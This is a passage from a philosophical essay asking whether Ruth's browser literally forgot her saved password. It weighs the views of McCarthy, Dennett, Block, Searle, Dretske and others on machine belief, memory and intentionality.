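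On intentionality, the philosopher Fred Dretske proposes that a sign means something to a system only if the right causal connections link it to what it stands for. Hauser replies that numbers don't cause anything, so all we could require is some ability to count, and he thinks Cal could count key presses. Rapaport points out that a pocket calculator can't do that, but says Cal does link the numerals on its buttons and display to internal states that function as numbers.

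Unity, the last candidate, is the requirement that a thinker have many connected mental abilities. Hauser answers with a laptop called Sparky, programmed to add by the same procedure as Cal. It would be strange to say that Sparky adds and Cal doesn't just because Sparky can also do other things. Hauser also offers a positive test, by which Cal calculates if a person could follow its procedure by hand and would be calculating in doing so.

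In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Artificial Intelligence*, Hauser extends the point to other verbs. We say that computers detect key presses, try to initialize their printers and search for available devices. People who deny that machines think when asked directly still say these things, and would find it hard to stop. Hauser concludes that we should take such descriptions at face value unless a credible theory of thought gives us a reason not to.

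The hand test gives a mixed result for Ruth's browser. Suppose she does the browser's job herself, with a box of cards that each carry a web address and a password. When she looks through the cards for her email's address, she is certainly searching, and when she finds the matching card, she recognises the address. If her son has taken the card away, she will find nothing, but that isn't forgetting, because she may never have known what was on the card. So by Hauser's test, which works so well for calculating, the browser searches and recognises, but it hasn't forgotten the password when it fails to find it.

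An inflationist can say that Ruth stands in for only one part of the browser, and that the whole system of Ruth and cards has lost the information. McCarthy answers Searle's Chinese Room in the same way, crediting the understanding of Chinese to the set of rules and not to the person following them. This may be right, but it means that forgetting, unlike adding, can't be checked by asking what a person following the same steps would be doing. The inflationist has to rely on the functional role instead.

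### Three beliefs and no more

The standard objection is that this sets the bar so low that thermostats have beliefs. In a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), John Searle, the best-known critic of McCarthy's position, recalls asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy named three: too hot, too cold and just right. Searle says he admires McCarthy's courage, but he plainly expects readers to conclude that any theory that leads to this answer is flawed.

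McCarthy had already accepted the consequence, "partly as a provocation", as he put it in 1979. By his criteria, the thermostat's three beliefs are consistent, come from observation, and, together with its goal that the room should be OK, lead it to send the right message to the furnace. It does no reasoning and has no opinion about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo. It also doesn't need to understand the concept of being too cold, because the words "too cold" belong to our language, not the thermostat's. If someone cuts the wires to the furnace, McCarthy would still like to say that the thermostat knows whether the room is too cold, since saying so may help with the repair.

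McCarthy concedes that attributing beliefs to a thermostat has modest intellectual benefit, but maintains that the concept is useful for richer systems. His comparison with zero and one shows that a trivial instance of a concept can still be a genuine one, since zero really is a number. However, zero is a number because of its place in arithmetic, and painting "0" on a door doesn't make the door a number. Searle would say that the thermostat is like the door. To answer Searle, McCarthy would first have to answer the holist, who doubts that three unconnected states are beliefs at all.

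McCarthy's standard for belief excludes some things. Stones fail it, and he finds it hard to attribute beliefs to cars, although they are more complicated than thermostats. A thermostat meets his standard but doesn't meet the definition of forgetting given above. Once the room warms up, the thermostat no longer registers that it was cold, but it no longer needs that information either, so its belief has only changed. Ruth's browser, by contrast, stores her password for months without any current input that indicates what the password is. Forgetting requires more than McCarthy's weakest kind of belief, because the information must first have been stored.

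We might also require that stored information take part in inference and serve several goals. That would exclude the simple browser of case A, which uses each record almost entirely to fill in one box, but it wouldn't exclude every password manager. Some warn users that two accounts share a password, or that a password is on a list of stolen ones, and suggest a new one. Such a program combines two records to reach a conclusion that neither contains, and its records serve the goal of keeping accounts safe as well as that of filling in boxes. Those goals can conflict, as when the program withholds a password from a page that looks like a forgery.

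This makes the higher bar look arbitrary. If it is the right one, Ruth's browser might be unable to forget anything until an update adds a warning about reused passwords. Rapaport's examples have the same effect. He imagines calculators that can do less and less, down to one that can only add 2 and 3, then a piece of cardboard with "2 + 3 =" on one side and "5" on the other, and finally a sheet of paper with the whole sum written on it. He suspects that the boundary lies between devices that run programs and static texts, though he admits he would struggle to say exactly where. His boundary would separate the running browser from a copy of its password file in a drawer, which seems right, but it wouldn't separate the browser from the thermostat.

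Hauser demands that anyone who requires a range of abilities say which abilities, how many, and above all why those. There is at least the beginning of a reason to require inference and several goals. If a record only ever makes the browser put "tulip47" in a certain box, we can describe the record equally well as the information that the password is tulip47 or as an instruction to type "tulip47" there. A password manager that also compares the string with those for other sites, and withholds it from a suspicious page, uses the record in ways that make more sense if the record contains information about a password.

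So a threshold of this kind could be principled without being sharp. It would count against a literal reading of "forgot" for the simplest browser, because forgetting is losing information, and the browser may only have lost an instruction. It would support a literal reading for a password manager that has several uses for what it stores, though the manager would still rank far below a cat. A drawback is that some simple animals may respond to what they detect in only one way, and we would have to say that they have no information either.

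### One mental state or a mind like ours

People often resist saying that a laptop forgot because they hear it as a claim about what sort of thing a laptop is. McCarthy tries to prevent this reading by attributing mental qualities one at a time, without bundling them into a concept of mind. He says present machines have "rather varied little minds", each with a few mental qualities that differ from machine to machine. In *Notes on article for Psychology Today* (1983), his preparatory notes for the later article, he answers the question of whether machines think with "Yes, but not much at present." He declines to discuss objections of the form "Unless it also does X", which lets him avoid an objection of exactly that form from holists about belief.

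Rapaport distinguishes two senses of "thinking". In the minimal sense, a thing thinks if it has at least one mental ability, so Cal thinks. In the maximal sense, it must have most or all mental abilities, roughly enough to pass for a person in conversation, so Cal doesn't think. Rapaport accepts Hauser's argument for the minimal sense but finds the result unremarkable, and compares it to the claim that thermostats have beliefs, which he also accepts.

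Hauser answers that philosophers such as Searle and Dretske deny that calculators have even one mental ability, so the minimal claim is worth arguing over. He adds that the maximal standard would exclude his cat, who knows where her food bowl is but couldn't hold a conversation. He also doubts that there are two senses, because "contains water" means the same thing for Lake Michigan as for a glass, even though the lake contains far more.

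If he is right, Ruth can say that her laptop has forgotten her password, in the same sense that she forgets things, without implying that it has a mind like hers. The laptop needn't have other memories that might help it, or care that it has locked her out. But the comparison with water works because we already know that the glass and the lake contain the same stuff. A deflationist doubts that a browser's record and Ruth's memory are the same kind of thing, and will say that the laptop has no memory of Ruth's kind at all.

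## Does it matter that the attribution helps us predict the computer?

McCarthy distinguished an attribution's usefulness from its legitimacy, but Dennett thinks that legitimacy can only consist in the right sort of usefulness. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, holds that to believe something is to be a system that we can reliably predict by treating it as a rational agent, where the most predictive interpretation includes that belief. On this view, we find out whether the laptop once knew Ruth's password and no longer does by seeing how well that attribution helps us predict what the laptop will do. Dennett would use this test, rather than a comparison of the laptop's disk with Ruth's brain, to settle whether it has the kind of memory she has.

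### Three ways to predict a login box

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) uses a chess computer to distinguish three strategies of prediction, which he calls stances. Each also gives a prediction for case A, in which Ruth's son has deleted the record and she is opening her email's login page.

When we take the physical stance, we predict what a thing will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. To predict that the laptop's password box will stay empty, we would need to know the state of the disk, the memory chips and the processor, and trace every effect through to the screen. This would work in principle, but people mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that a computer will do nothing because it isn't plugged in.

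From the design stance, we ignore the physics and assume that the thing will work as its designers intended. For case A, we then need only the rule that the browser prompts the user for the password if no record matches the page's address. The prediction is the same for any kind of disk, though it may fail if the disk is faulty.

From the intentional stance, we also assume that the thing is rational. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. We treat the browser as wanting to get Ruth into her email and no longer knowing the password, so we predict that it will ask her for it.

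In *True Believers*, Dennett suggests that we start by attributing to a system every truth relevant to its interests that its experience has made available. He admits that this attributes too much to people, because they forget things. Ruth typed her password and agreed to save it, so she expected the browser to know it from then on. When she sees the empty box, saying that the browser "forgot" lets her withdraw that one attribution and keep the others.

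But to make this prediction, we need only assume that the browser doesn't know the password. In case C, where it never saved one, we would correctly predict by the same reasoning that it will ask for it. Whether the browser forgot or never knew depends on its past, so the evidence for "forgot" has to include the months when it filled in the password box.

In case B the record is still there, but Dennett thinks having information takes more than storing it. His example is a sheikh who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but knows no English. The sheikh may in some sense possess the information in it, but not in a sense that would help us predict what he does. A browser that has lost its key is in much the same position, so from the intentional stance it no longer knows the password in case B either.

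### When the design stance is enough

Only two of the three stances are practical in case A, and the design stance is the safer one. Suppose Ruth keeps a file called "My passwords" on her desktop. An agent that wanted to get her into her email, and had forgotten the password, would look there. The browser won't, and nobody who knew its rule would expect it to. We could add that the browser doesn't know about the file, but we will soon need more excuses of this kind. Dennett himself observes that as we discover more failures of rationality in a system, we eventually stop assuming it is rational and predict it from the design stance.

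A chess program is different. Dennett wrote in 1971 that the best ones had already become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. An opponent does better to ask which move would be best for the program. According to Dennett, perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position have any merit, so asking this rules out most moves even when it doesn't single one out. A player much weaker than the program will often fail to see its best move, but she can be fairly confident that it won't give away its queen for nothing.

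The browser is a better candidate for having beliefs than a lectern is, even though we don't need to attribute beliefs to either. *True Believers* contains the example of a lectern that we could say believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. We would correctly predict that it will stay put, but we already knew that it would, and chose the belief and the desire to fit. This seems to support the view that the chess program has beliefs and the browser doesn't, since we need to attribute beliefs only to the chess program. But the browser, unlike the lectern, does different things on different days, and someone who had never heard of a database could predict some of them by thinking about what it knows.

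That seems to make the browser's beliefs depend on who is watching. Ruth finds it useful to say that the browser has forgotten, while her son, who understands browsers, doesn't need to. Dennett thinks it would be intolerable for something to be a believer to one observer but not to a cleverer one. Developing an objection of Robert Nozick's, he imagines Martians who know enough physics to predict the stock market from the movements of particles. They would no more need to attribute beliefs to us than an engineer needs to attribute them to a thermostat, but we would still have beliefs. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors, the Martians predict the exact motions of his fingers as he dials. But they miss a real pattern unless they also see that countless other motions would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market.

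So a deflationist's better argument is that Ruth's son misses nothing by doing without the word "forgot", not just that he can do without it. The Martians missed what many different physical events have in common, but the design stance already captures this for the browser, since the rule about missing records applies whatever disk they were on and however her son deleted them. An inflationist could reply that he misses what the browser has in common with Ruth's husband when her husband forgets the alarm code. That similarity is real but narrow. Dennett requires a believer's behaviour to be "reliably and voluminously" predictable from the intentional stance, and the stance yields few predictions about a simple browser.

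### The pattern in a thousand logins

If the attribution does help, then on an instrumentalist reading this shows only that it is a good tool, as a contour line helps a walker although there is no line on the hill. Much of what Dennett wrote in 1971 fits this reading, and a deflationist can accept both. Dennett calls the decision to adopt the intentional stance "pragmatic", and points out that our predictions about the chess computer are the same whether we speak of its beliefs, its "belief-analogues" or its "Intentional whatnots". We can take the intentional stance to play against it, the design stance to redesign it and the physical stance to repair it, without inconsistency.

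Twenty years later, in *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) made a stronger claim about the patterns that the intentional stance picks out. He proposed that data contain a real pattern if they have a description shorter than the "bit map", which lists every item. If no shorter description exists, the data are random. He illustrated this with six pictures of 900 dots each, all printed from the same design of five black bars but with different amounts of random noise. We can transmit a nearly clean picture by describing the bars and listing the few dots that don't fit. The noisiest picture has so many exceptions that we might as well send all 900 dots.

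The same test works on an invented log of 1,000 of Ruth's login attempts, with a 1 for each time the browser filled in the box and a 0 for each time it didn't. The raw list takes 1,000 bits. Suppose the browser filled in the box on the first 950 attempts and left it empty on the last 50, after her son had deleted the record, except that 12 attempts went the other way. Instead of sending the list, we can state the rule and say which attempts broke it. There are about 2 × 10²⁷ ways of choosing 12 attempts out of 1,000, and to specify one of them takes

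log₂ [1000! / (12! × 988!)] ≈ 91 bits.

We need about 10 more bits to specify when the change came, another 10 for the number of exceptions, and some for the form of the rule, but the total can still be far below 1,000. By Dennett's test, the log contains a real pattern. With 500 exceptions, specifying which they were would take about 995 bits, and the other bits would bring the total above 1,000.

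But we can't use the test to decide what to call the pattern. "The browser knew the password until attempt 950 and then forgot it" leads us to expect 950 ones followed by 50 zeros. So does "The browser had the record until attempt 950 and then someone deleted it." The same 12 attempts are exceptions to both rules, so listing them takes 91 bits either way. One sentence may be a few letters shorter, but that difference comes from English, not the laptop. The log compresses well because something changed after attempt 950, whichever way we describe the change.

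A bigger log covering hundreds of laptops with deleted records or missing keys wouldn't help either. "It forgot the password" would be shorter than separate reports of deleted records and missing keys, but so would the general paraphrase, "It no longer has the password in a form it can use."

In *Is any pattern nonreal?*, published in a volume on Dennett's idea, McAllister (2026) discusses a more general version of this difficulty. McAllister notes that data exhibit many patterns, and that anyone who thinks only some of them matter needs a way to tell which.

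Dennett allows several real patterns in the same data. Suppose Ruth's son notices that nine of the 12 exceptions fall on every hundredth attempt, when the browser is restarting after an update. The other three take only about 27 bits to specify, though his extra rule takes some bits too. He might tell his mother that her simpler pattern is a mere appearance. Dennett describes a similar dispute between two people who bet on what comes next in a series, in which the one with the cruder rule replies that he would be broke if his pattern were an illusion. So the son's better predictions don't make Ruth's pattern unreal, though she may still have given it the wrong name.

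### Aunt Bubbles forgets

The philosopher Ned Block (1995), in *The mind as the software of the brain*, describes an imaginary machine that we could successfully predict as if it were intelligent, although it has no intelligence at all. He starts with a version of the Turing test in which a judge types messages for an hour and has to tell whether a computer or a person is answering. Nobody can type more than a certain number of characters in an hour, so the judge could type only finitely many things. Block imagines programmers who list every possible opening remark and write one sensible reply to each, the reply that his Aunt Bubbles would give. Under each reply they list everything the judge could type next, with a reply to each, and they continue until the hour is up. The machine finds the judge's words in this table and prints the stored reply. It converses as well as Aunt Bubbles does,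 but Block says it has "the intelligence of a juke-box", because the programmers thought of every clever remark in advance.

Block is attacking the Turing test and behaviourism, and doesn't mention Dennett, but his machine is awkward for anyone who thinks that being predictable as a believer is enough to be one. It is especially awkward in the case of forgetting. Suppose the judge types "My password is tulip47" and asks for it half an hour later. The programmers know Aunt Bubbles, so the stored reply is "Oh dear, it's gone." We would predict this reply very well from the intentional stance by supposing that the machine had forgotten. But the machine has lost nothing, because its place in the table still depends on whether the judge typed "tulip47" or "tulip48", and the programmers could just as easily have written "tulip47" as the reply.

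Block agrees that the machine is too big to exist. With only 30 keys, there are about 3.5 × 10²⁹ possible remarks of 20 characters, and the machine would need an answer to each of them just to handle the first remark. But his argument only requires the machine to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition. If being intelligent just meant being able to pass the test, an unintelligent machine that passed would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor, whatever the laws of physics. He also denies that he is being chauvinistic towards machines. He objects to the table because it is an unintelligent way to process information, not because it differs from ours. His general doctrine, which he calls psychologism in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, is that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it.

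*True Believers* provides material for a better reply, though Dennett doesn't present it as an answer to Block. He points out that making a system handle 10% more inputs or words tends to increase its internal complexity by orders of magnitude, which can soon exceed the capacity of the largest computers. The brain handles enormous variety while staying small and fast, so it must represent things compactly. By the same reasoning, if a real machine keeps behaving as the intentional stance predicts in situations nobody planned for, that is strong evidence that it isn't relying on a giant table. The reply doesn't work for Block's machine, which is imaginary and so isn't bound by physical limits. In that case, Dennett would have to accept that the machine has beliefs, add a condition about what goes on inside a believer, or refuse to trust our judgements about so strange an object.

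Ruth's password database is also a small table of stored answers. Looking up answers in a table is a stupid way to hold a conversation, but it may be a perfectly good way to remember a password, since people don't usually work their passwords out either. So Block's example gives us no particular reason to deny that the browser remembers. It does suggest that we can't establish from the browser's behaviour alone that it remembers or has forgotten.

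### Sorta remembering

Perhaps we shouldn't ask for a yes or a no. Dennett wrote in 1981 that there is "no magic moment" in the transition from a thermostat to a system that really represents the world. He imagines improving a thermostat bit by bit. It gets an eye that can pick out shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough knowledge of geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. Later it chooses its own fuel and buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition gives its internal states a larger role, but no single addition turns it into a believer.

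Dennett later called this way of thinking the "sorta operator", in a passage quoted in the blog post *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine* (2013). There were sorta mammals before there were mammals, and he thinks we need the same gradualism to understand how material mechanisms could make up a mind. Big Think quotes him as saying that there is "no principled line" above which true comprehension is found, even in people. Presumably, then, Ruth's browser sorta remembered her password, much as Dennett says in his reply to Bennett and Hacker that parts of the brain "sort of" believe things.

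Dennett's "sorta" is attractive because a flat yes and a flat no both sound wrong to many people. But the word has two senses. A foothill is sorta a mountain because it has less of what makes something a mountain, while a rocking horse is sorta a horse only because it looks like one. Dennett means the first sense. A deflationist will say that the second fits the browser, which only looks as if it has a mental state. Gradualism alone doesn't refute this, since mammals evolved gradually and it doesn't follow that a wasp is sorta a mammal.

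It also matters which word "sorta" applies to. In case A, the browser sorta knew the password and then lost it completely. Ruth fully knew hers and has lost part of it, since she remembers only that it began with a flower. We could say that both sorta forgot, but we would mean quite different things.

Nor do these cases line up on a single scale. The browser's record is more exact than Ruth's memory, but it does far less. The server in case D can recognise the password but not recall it. To explain how much each sorta remembers, we would have to list what each can do, and it is hard to see what "sorta" would add to that list. Dennett would probably be content with the list. He sums up his outlook in *Back from the Drawing Board* (1993): "Once you've explained everything that happens, you've explained everything." If he is right, "the browser sorta remembered" is a good answer, though vague.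 But if remembering also requires something that doesn't come in degrees, such as an aboutness that isn't derived from us (Dennett denies that even people have underived aboutness), "sorta" doesn't settle whether the browser remembered.

### Why both sides can claim Dennett

Deflationists have some grounds for quoting Dennett. His 1971 definition of an intentional system explicitly doesn't say that such systems really have beliefs. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore quote a 1987 passage in which he sketches what he sees as an emerging consensus that "strictly speaking, ontologically speaking, there are no such things as beliefs", although talk of them is "practically indispensable". Inflationists can quote his statement in *True Believers* that being predictable in the right way is all there is to "really and truly believing" something. They can also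 point out that he treats the patterns in *Real Patterns* as real whether or not anyone has noticed them.

Dennett's favourite comparison, of beliefs to centres of gravity, has also drawn opposite objections. He reports that Peter Smith objected that centres of gravity are only useful fictions, while Fred Dretske objected that they are perfectly real. Dennett himself thinks some abstract objects deserve to be taken seriously because they help us describe real forces. As a contrast, he defines his "lost sock center" as the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost. This point is as well defined as a centre of gravity, but scientists have no use for it.

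Dennett regrets once letting Block call him an instrumentalist, because people then took him to hold that electrons are no more real than the Equator. He also came to think it was a tactical mistake to call his position "mild realism". He now refuses all these labels, and says he will feel obliged to put his view in the metaphysicians' terms once they agree among themselves about smiles, voices and haircuts.

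Dennett rejects an assumption that both sides usually share, that once we know everything about how the browser behaves and works, there is a further question of whether it really forgot. In 1971, he described talk of messages and commands inside a system as a loan of intelligence, which the theorist has to repay by analysing away whatever is supposed to understand them. The loan has been repaid for Ruth's browser, because its programmers can explain every step. A deflationist may conclude that the browser therefore never knew anything. But Dennett thinks this is how we explain intelligence, and he expects to explain brains the same way.

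Dennett thinks such attributions can be true, so his view from 1981 onwards is the undemanding kind of inflationary view. But he never specifies how much predictable behaviour a believer needs, so a deflationist about ordinary browsers can accept his whole approach and reply that a password database doesn't have enough. His remarks on thermostats leave room for this reply, since he grants them about half a dozen beliefs but says he is "going along with the gag".

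## Is the stored password about anything for the computer itself?

Ruth also keeps her email password on a card in her desk. If the card burns, nobody will say that the card or the desk has forgotten the password, even though both held the right string. Many deflationists think her browser is like the card, however much it does with its record. In their view, the strings on the card and on the disk are about Ruth's email only because people use them that way, whereas Ruth's memory is about her email no matter how anyone uses or interprets it. If they are right, the laptop could not have forgotten the password, because the stored string was never about anything for the laptop itself.

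### Thirsty people and thirsty lawns

Searle (1992), in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, compares three sentences: "I am now thirsty", "My lawn is thirsty", and a report that the French words "j'ai grand soif" mean "I am very thirsty". If the first is true, the speaker is in a real mental state, which includes a desire to drink. Searle calls the intentionality, or aboutness, of this state intrinsic, and other philosophers call it original. The second is a figure of speech, since a dry lawn is only in a situation that would make us thirsty. Searle calls this as-if intentionality and stresses that it isn't a kind of intentionality at all. The third is literally true, but the French words mean this only because French speakers use them to express it, so the words' intentionality is real but derived.

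Ruth's memory of her password belongs with the first sentence and the card in her desk with the third. The record on her laptop's disk has derived intentionality, like the card, so it is literally a record of her email password. But "The laptop remembers my password" attributes something to the laptop itself, and Searle would group that sentence with the thirsty lawn. He gives the example of saying that his computer's memory is bigger than last year's. He calls such remarks "perfectly harmless" and expects some of them to acquire new literal meanings as the metaphors die. So he can accept that Ruth's laptop literally had a record of her password and lost it, but not that it literally forgot the password in the sense in which she forgets things.

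Searle's main argument for distinguishing intrinsic from as-if intentionality is that without the distinction, everything would have a mind. A falling stone behaves as if it wanted to reach the centre of the earth, and water running downhill behaves as if it were working out the easiest route. Searle also quotes a pharmacology journal's description of the gut as "a highly intelligent organ" with "decision making ability", and asks whether anyone really thinks this "gut brain" is no different in principle from the brain.

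Dennett and McCarthy can exclude the stone without Searle's distinction, though, just as they exclude lecterns and other things that only sit or fall. The gut is harder for them to exclude because it responds differently to different meals, so they might have to grant it a few very simple beliefs. Searle has hard cases too. He isn't sure what to say about fleas and grasshoppers, but he doesn't think marginal cases threaten the distinction.

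### Matching squiggles

The Chinese room argument is Searle's best-known reason for denying that symbols mean anything to a computer. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, was criticising claims about programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues had written at Yale. These programs answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man gets a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying, and the program can answer that he didn't eat it, though the story doesn't say so. Some people held that such a program literally understood the story. Searle argues, in outline, as follows:

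1. Searle knows no Chinese. In a locked room, he receives batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for which symbols to hand back. The rules identify the symbols only by their shapes.
2. Unknown to him, the batches contain stories and questions. With practice, his answers become as good as a native speaker's.
3. In following the rules, he does everything that a computer does in running the program.
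4. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese.
5. So running the program isn't enough for understanding Chinese, and a computer that only runs the program doesn't understand Chinese either.

Ruth could do her browser's job in the same way, using a box of cards in a script that she can't read. When a slip of paper comes under the door, she finds the card whose top line has the same shapes and copies out the bottom line. She might be logging someone in to a bank, but she would know only that one squiggle goes with another. The browser also just compares strings of characters, which it can do whether or not it takes one string to be an address and the other to be a password.

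Some researchers answered Searle with the systems reply. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, they argued that his example directs our attention to the wrong candidate for understanding. In their view, the man in the room is only part of a larger system, which includes the rules and the stacks of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese.

Searle replies that he could memorise the rules and symbols and work outdoors. The entire system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Someone might say that he now contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese, but Searle thinks these are nothing alike. With the English one he knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while with the Chinese one he knows only which squiggle follows which. He argues that the only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with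 understanding is that it gives good answers, and the example was meant to show that good answers aren't enough.

Searle's reply relies on the unsupported assumption that if he doesn't understand Chinese, no part of him can. A part may have a property that the whole lacks. Ruth's heart, for example, weighs less than a bag of sugar, although Ruth weighs more. So memorising the rules doesn't refute the systems reply, though it may make that reply less appealing.

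The systems reply is much less tempting for passwords than for the Chinese room, where its appeal comes from the quality of the room's Chinese. A system that only outputs one string for each address gives us little reason to think it understands what a password is. An inflationist might answer that remembering doesn't require understanding, since a small child can remember her mother's PIN as a rhyme with no idea what it is for. But if the child later loses it, she has forgotten a rhyme, so the example doesn't support Ruth's complaint that the laptop has forgotten her email password.

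Searle thinks that a machine can understand things, because he thinks brains are machines. He denies only that running a program is ever enough for understanding. Ruth's laptop is more than a program. Its record exists because she typed the password, and that password opens a real mailbox. Perhaps these connections give the record a meaning that the shapes of the symbols could not.

### Carrying information without using it

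Fred Dretske allows that signs inside a machine can have meanings through connections of this sort, but he argues in *Machines and the Mental* (1985), a lecture to the American Philosophical Association, that this does not make the machine a thinker. Beckermann quotes and criticises the lecture's central passages in *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen* (1989).

Dretske's main example is a police dog that wags its tail when it smells marijuana in a suitcase. A state of the dog's brain occurs when marijuana is nearby, so in one sense that state means that marijuana is present. The same state makes the tail move, but Dretske denies that the dog believes there is marijuana in the suitcase, because "it isn't the fact that it means this that explains the tail movement". When the dog's handler smells marijuana and wags a finger, Dretske thinks the meaning of the handler's inner state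 does help to explain the movement. He thinks machines are like the dog, in that the meaning of their internal states doesn't help to explain what they do.

According to Dretske, a meaning can have physical effects even though it is abstract, just as the difference in weight between a basketball and a bowling ball is abstract but can tip a balance. He gives the example of a doorbell, whose ringing means that someone is at the door because ringing and visitors regularly go together. Someone who has been exposed to this correlation comes to react to the bell in a new way. The correlation therefore both gives the ringing its meaning and helps to explain her reaction.

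We can try this on case A, before Ruth's son deleted the record. In Dretske's sense, the record meant that her email password was "tulip47", because it was there as a result of her typing that string and would have been different if she had typed another. It also caused the browser to fill in the box. To test whether its meaning played any part, suppose Ruth's husband changes the email password from his phone, so that the stored string stays the same but no longer matches the account. The browser will still put "tulip47" in the box, which suggests that only the string affected what the browser did. In that case, the deletion removed something that carried information, but the browser had never used it as information. Dretske (1986), in *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, adds that symbols aren't information in the true sense unless they have some relevance for whatever is manipulating them. The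 password is relevant to Ruth, but it is hard to see how it could be relevant to her browser.

Ruth would fail this test as well. If her husband hadn't told her about the change, she too would type "tulip47". Beckermann makes this sort of objection with a dog called Hasso, who has learned that a bell means food in the kitchen. If Hasso's owner starts ringing the bell when it is raining instead, the bell now means rain, but Hasso will still run to the kitchen. Beckermann thinks people are no different. If the meaning of a sign could by itself make a person shout "Fire!", she would have to shout it at every sign with that meaning, including sentences in languages she had never learned. She shouts because she associates that meaning with the sign. Animals can also associate meanings with signs, and by Dretske's own account of the doorbell, Hasso's behaviour depends on meaning as much as ours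 does.

If Beckermann is right, we should ask whether the browser associates anything with the stored string. Suppose the browser offers to save a password only after a login succeeds. Then "tulip47" is in the database partly because it was the right password, and that helps explain why the browser now fills in the box. This is a little like the doorbell case, except that Hasso learned for himself that the bell went with food, whereas the browser's programmers already knew what a successful login indicates and wrote the rule accordingly. Dretske could say that the meaning made a difference only to the programmers. That would be harder to say of a browser that learned from repeated rejections, without a rule written for the purpose, to stop offering a password.

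In case D, the email company's server keeps only the salt *s* and the value *h* = *H*(*s*, *p*). In practice only one string will pass the server's test, so *h* carries plenty of information about which password is correct. The positions of the pins in a lock likewise carry information about the shape of the right key, but we can explain why the key turns by mentioning only the positions, not what they mean. By Dretske's standard, the server no more recognises the password than the lock recognises the key, so it has neither remembered nor forgotten anything. The point about successful logins doesn't help either. The browser saved "tulip47" because it had turned out to be right, but *p* became the right password only when the server stored *h*, so the server had nothing to get right at that moment.

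### A coin machine goes to Panama

Searle and Dretske both contrast the laptop with people, whose thoughts supposedly have meaning in a way that no machine's record does. Dennett thinks the contrast is mistaken. Later in their article, Dennett and Haugeland move their vending machine, which accepts American quarters and "makes mistakes" about slugs, to Panama. From 1966 to 1984, American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as quarters, and a standard vending machine can't tell the two apart. In Panama, accepting quarter-balboas is correct, and an American quarter counts as a slug. The state that used to mean "quarter" now means "quarter-balboa", although nothing inside the machine has changed. Its meaning depends on what people have selected the machine to do. If the machine got to Panama by accident, its first acceptance of a quarter-balboa means nothing until someone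 there puts the machine to use.

Believers in original intentionality accept all this, since they think the meaning of a vending machine's states was never more than a manner of speaking. Dennett then says the same about people. He imagines taking a man called Jones to a planet that has no horses but has schmorses, which only an expert with special equipment could tell from horses. When Jones sees one, he either mistakenly believes he is seeing a horse or correctly believes he is seeing a schmorse. Most people feel there must be a fact about which belief he has, however hard it is to discover, but Dennett denies that there is any deeper fact than there was about the vending machine. He also thinks the brain state of a shopper who remembers what to buy has only derived intentionality, like the ink on a written shopping list. On this view, Ruth's memory of her password has only derived intentionality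 too, like the card in her desk.

The browser's record could go through a similar change. Suppose the email company closes and a florist takes over its web address. Ruth opens an account with the florist and happens to choose the same username and password. When she next logs in, the browser fills in the password from its old record. We could say that the record is still of her email password and works by luck, or that it is already of her florist password, and nothing on the disk would show which description is right. We would probably start calling it the florist password once Ruth had come to rely on it to log in to the florist's site.

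Ruth's own thoughts don't seem unsettled in this way. She knows that she has had two accounts and can say which one she is thinking of. Jones can't do the same, because he doesn't know that schmorses exist. So Dennett's example makes it plausible that some of what people think depends on function and history, but it takes more argument to show that all of it does. Dennett refers readers to his book *The Intentional Stance* for the rest of the argument.

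If all aboutness is borrowed, ours must have a source too. Dennett says it is natural selection, which gave our brain states their functions as designers gave the vending machine's states theirs. But natural selection doesn't think about anything. If it can produce states that are about things, then aboutness can come from a source that has none, and we have no reason to treat the aboutness of the laptop's record as inferior just because engineers gave the record its function. Searle could reply that natural selection also explains why we have hearts, and hearts aren't about anything.

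### A record that is out of date

Dennett's treatment of the vending machine resembles theories on which a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. Egan (2013), in *How to think about mental content*, describes these theories as one version of what she calls the received view of representation in cognitive science. Another version relies on causal relations alone. Both must allow for states that are wrong, because beliefs can be false. Tree rings indicate a tree's age and smoke indicates fire, but neither can misrepresent anything. If smoke from a smoke machine leads us to expect a fire, the mistake is in our expectation.

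Functions make room for error because something can have a function and fail to perform it. Suppose again that Ruth's husband has changed the email password and the browser still has "tulip47". The record is no longer a guide to the current password, but judged only by what it correlates with, it isn't wrong, since it still accurately shows what Ruth once typed. It is wrong when judged by its function, which is to supply the password that works now. Functions also let us distinguish error from forgetting, as we do with people who misremember a password and people who have forgotten it. The laptop has the wrong password after her husband's change and no password after her son's deletion in case A.

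However, after the change Ruth's card is wrong too. If a function-based theory counts the browser's record as wrong because of what people want it for, it also counts the card as wrong, and nobody thinks that cards have beliefs. An inflationist can answer that the card does nothing until Ruth reads it, while the browser has its own routines that use the record. Part of the record's function is to guide those routines, so there is some sense in saying that the record is about the password for the computer itself and not only for Ruth. The deflationist will reply that engineers gave the routines their functions too.

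The server in case D is unusual for these theories, because to change Ruth's password is to replace *h*. So *h* can't fall out of date when someone changes the password, as the browser's record can. But if a disk fault alters *h*, the server will reject "tulip47", and we could say either that the server now has Ruth's password wrong or that her account no longer has a working password. A function-based theory favours the first description, because *h* is there to match whatever she chose.

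### Two meanings of "derived"

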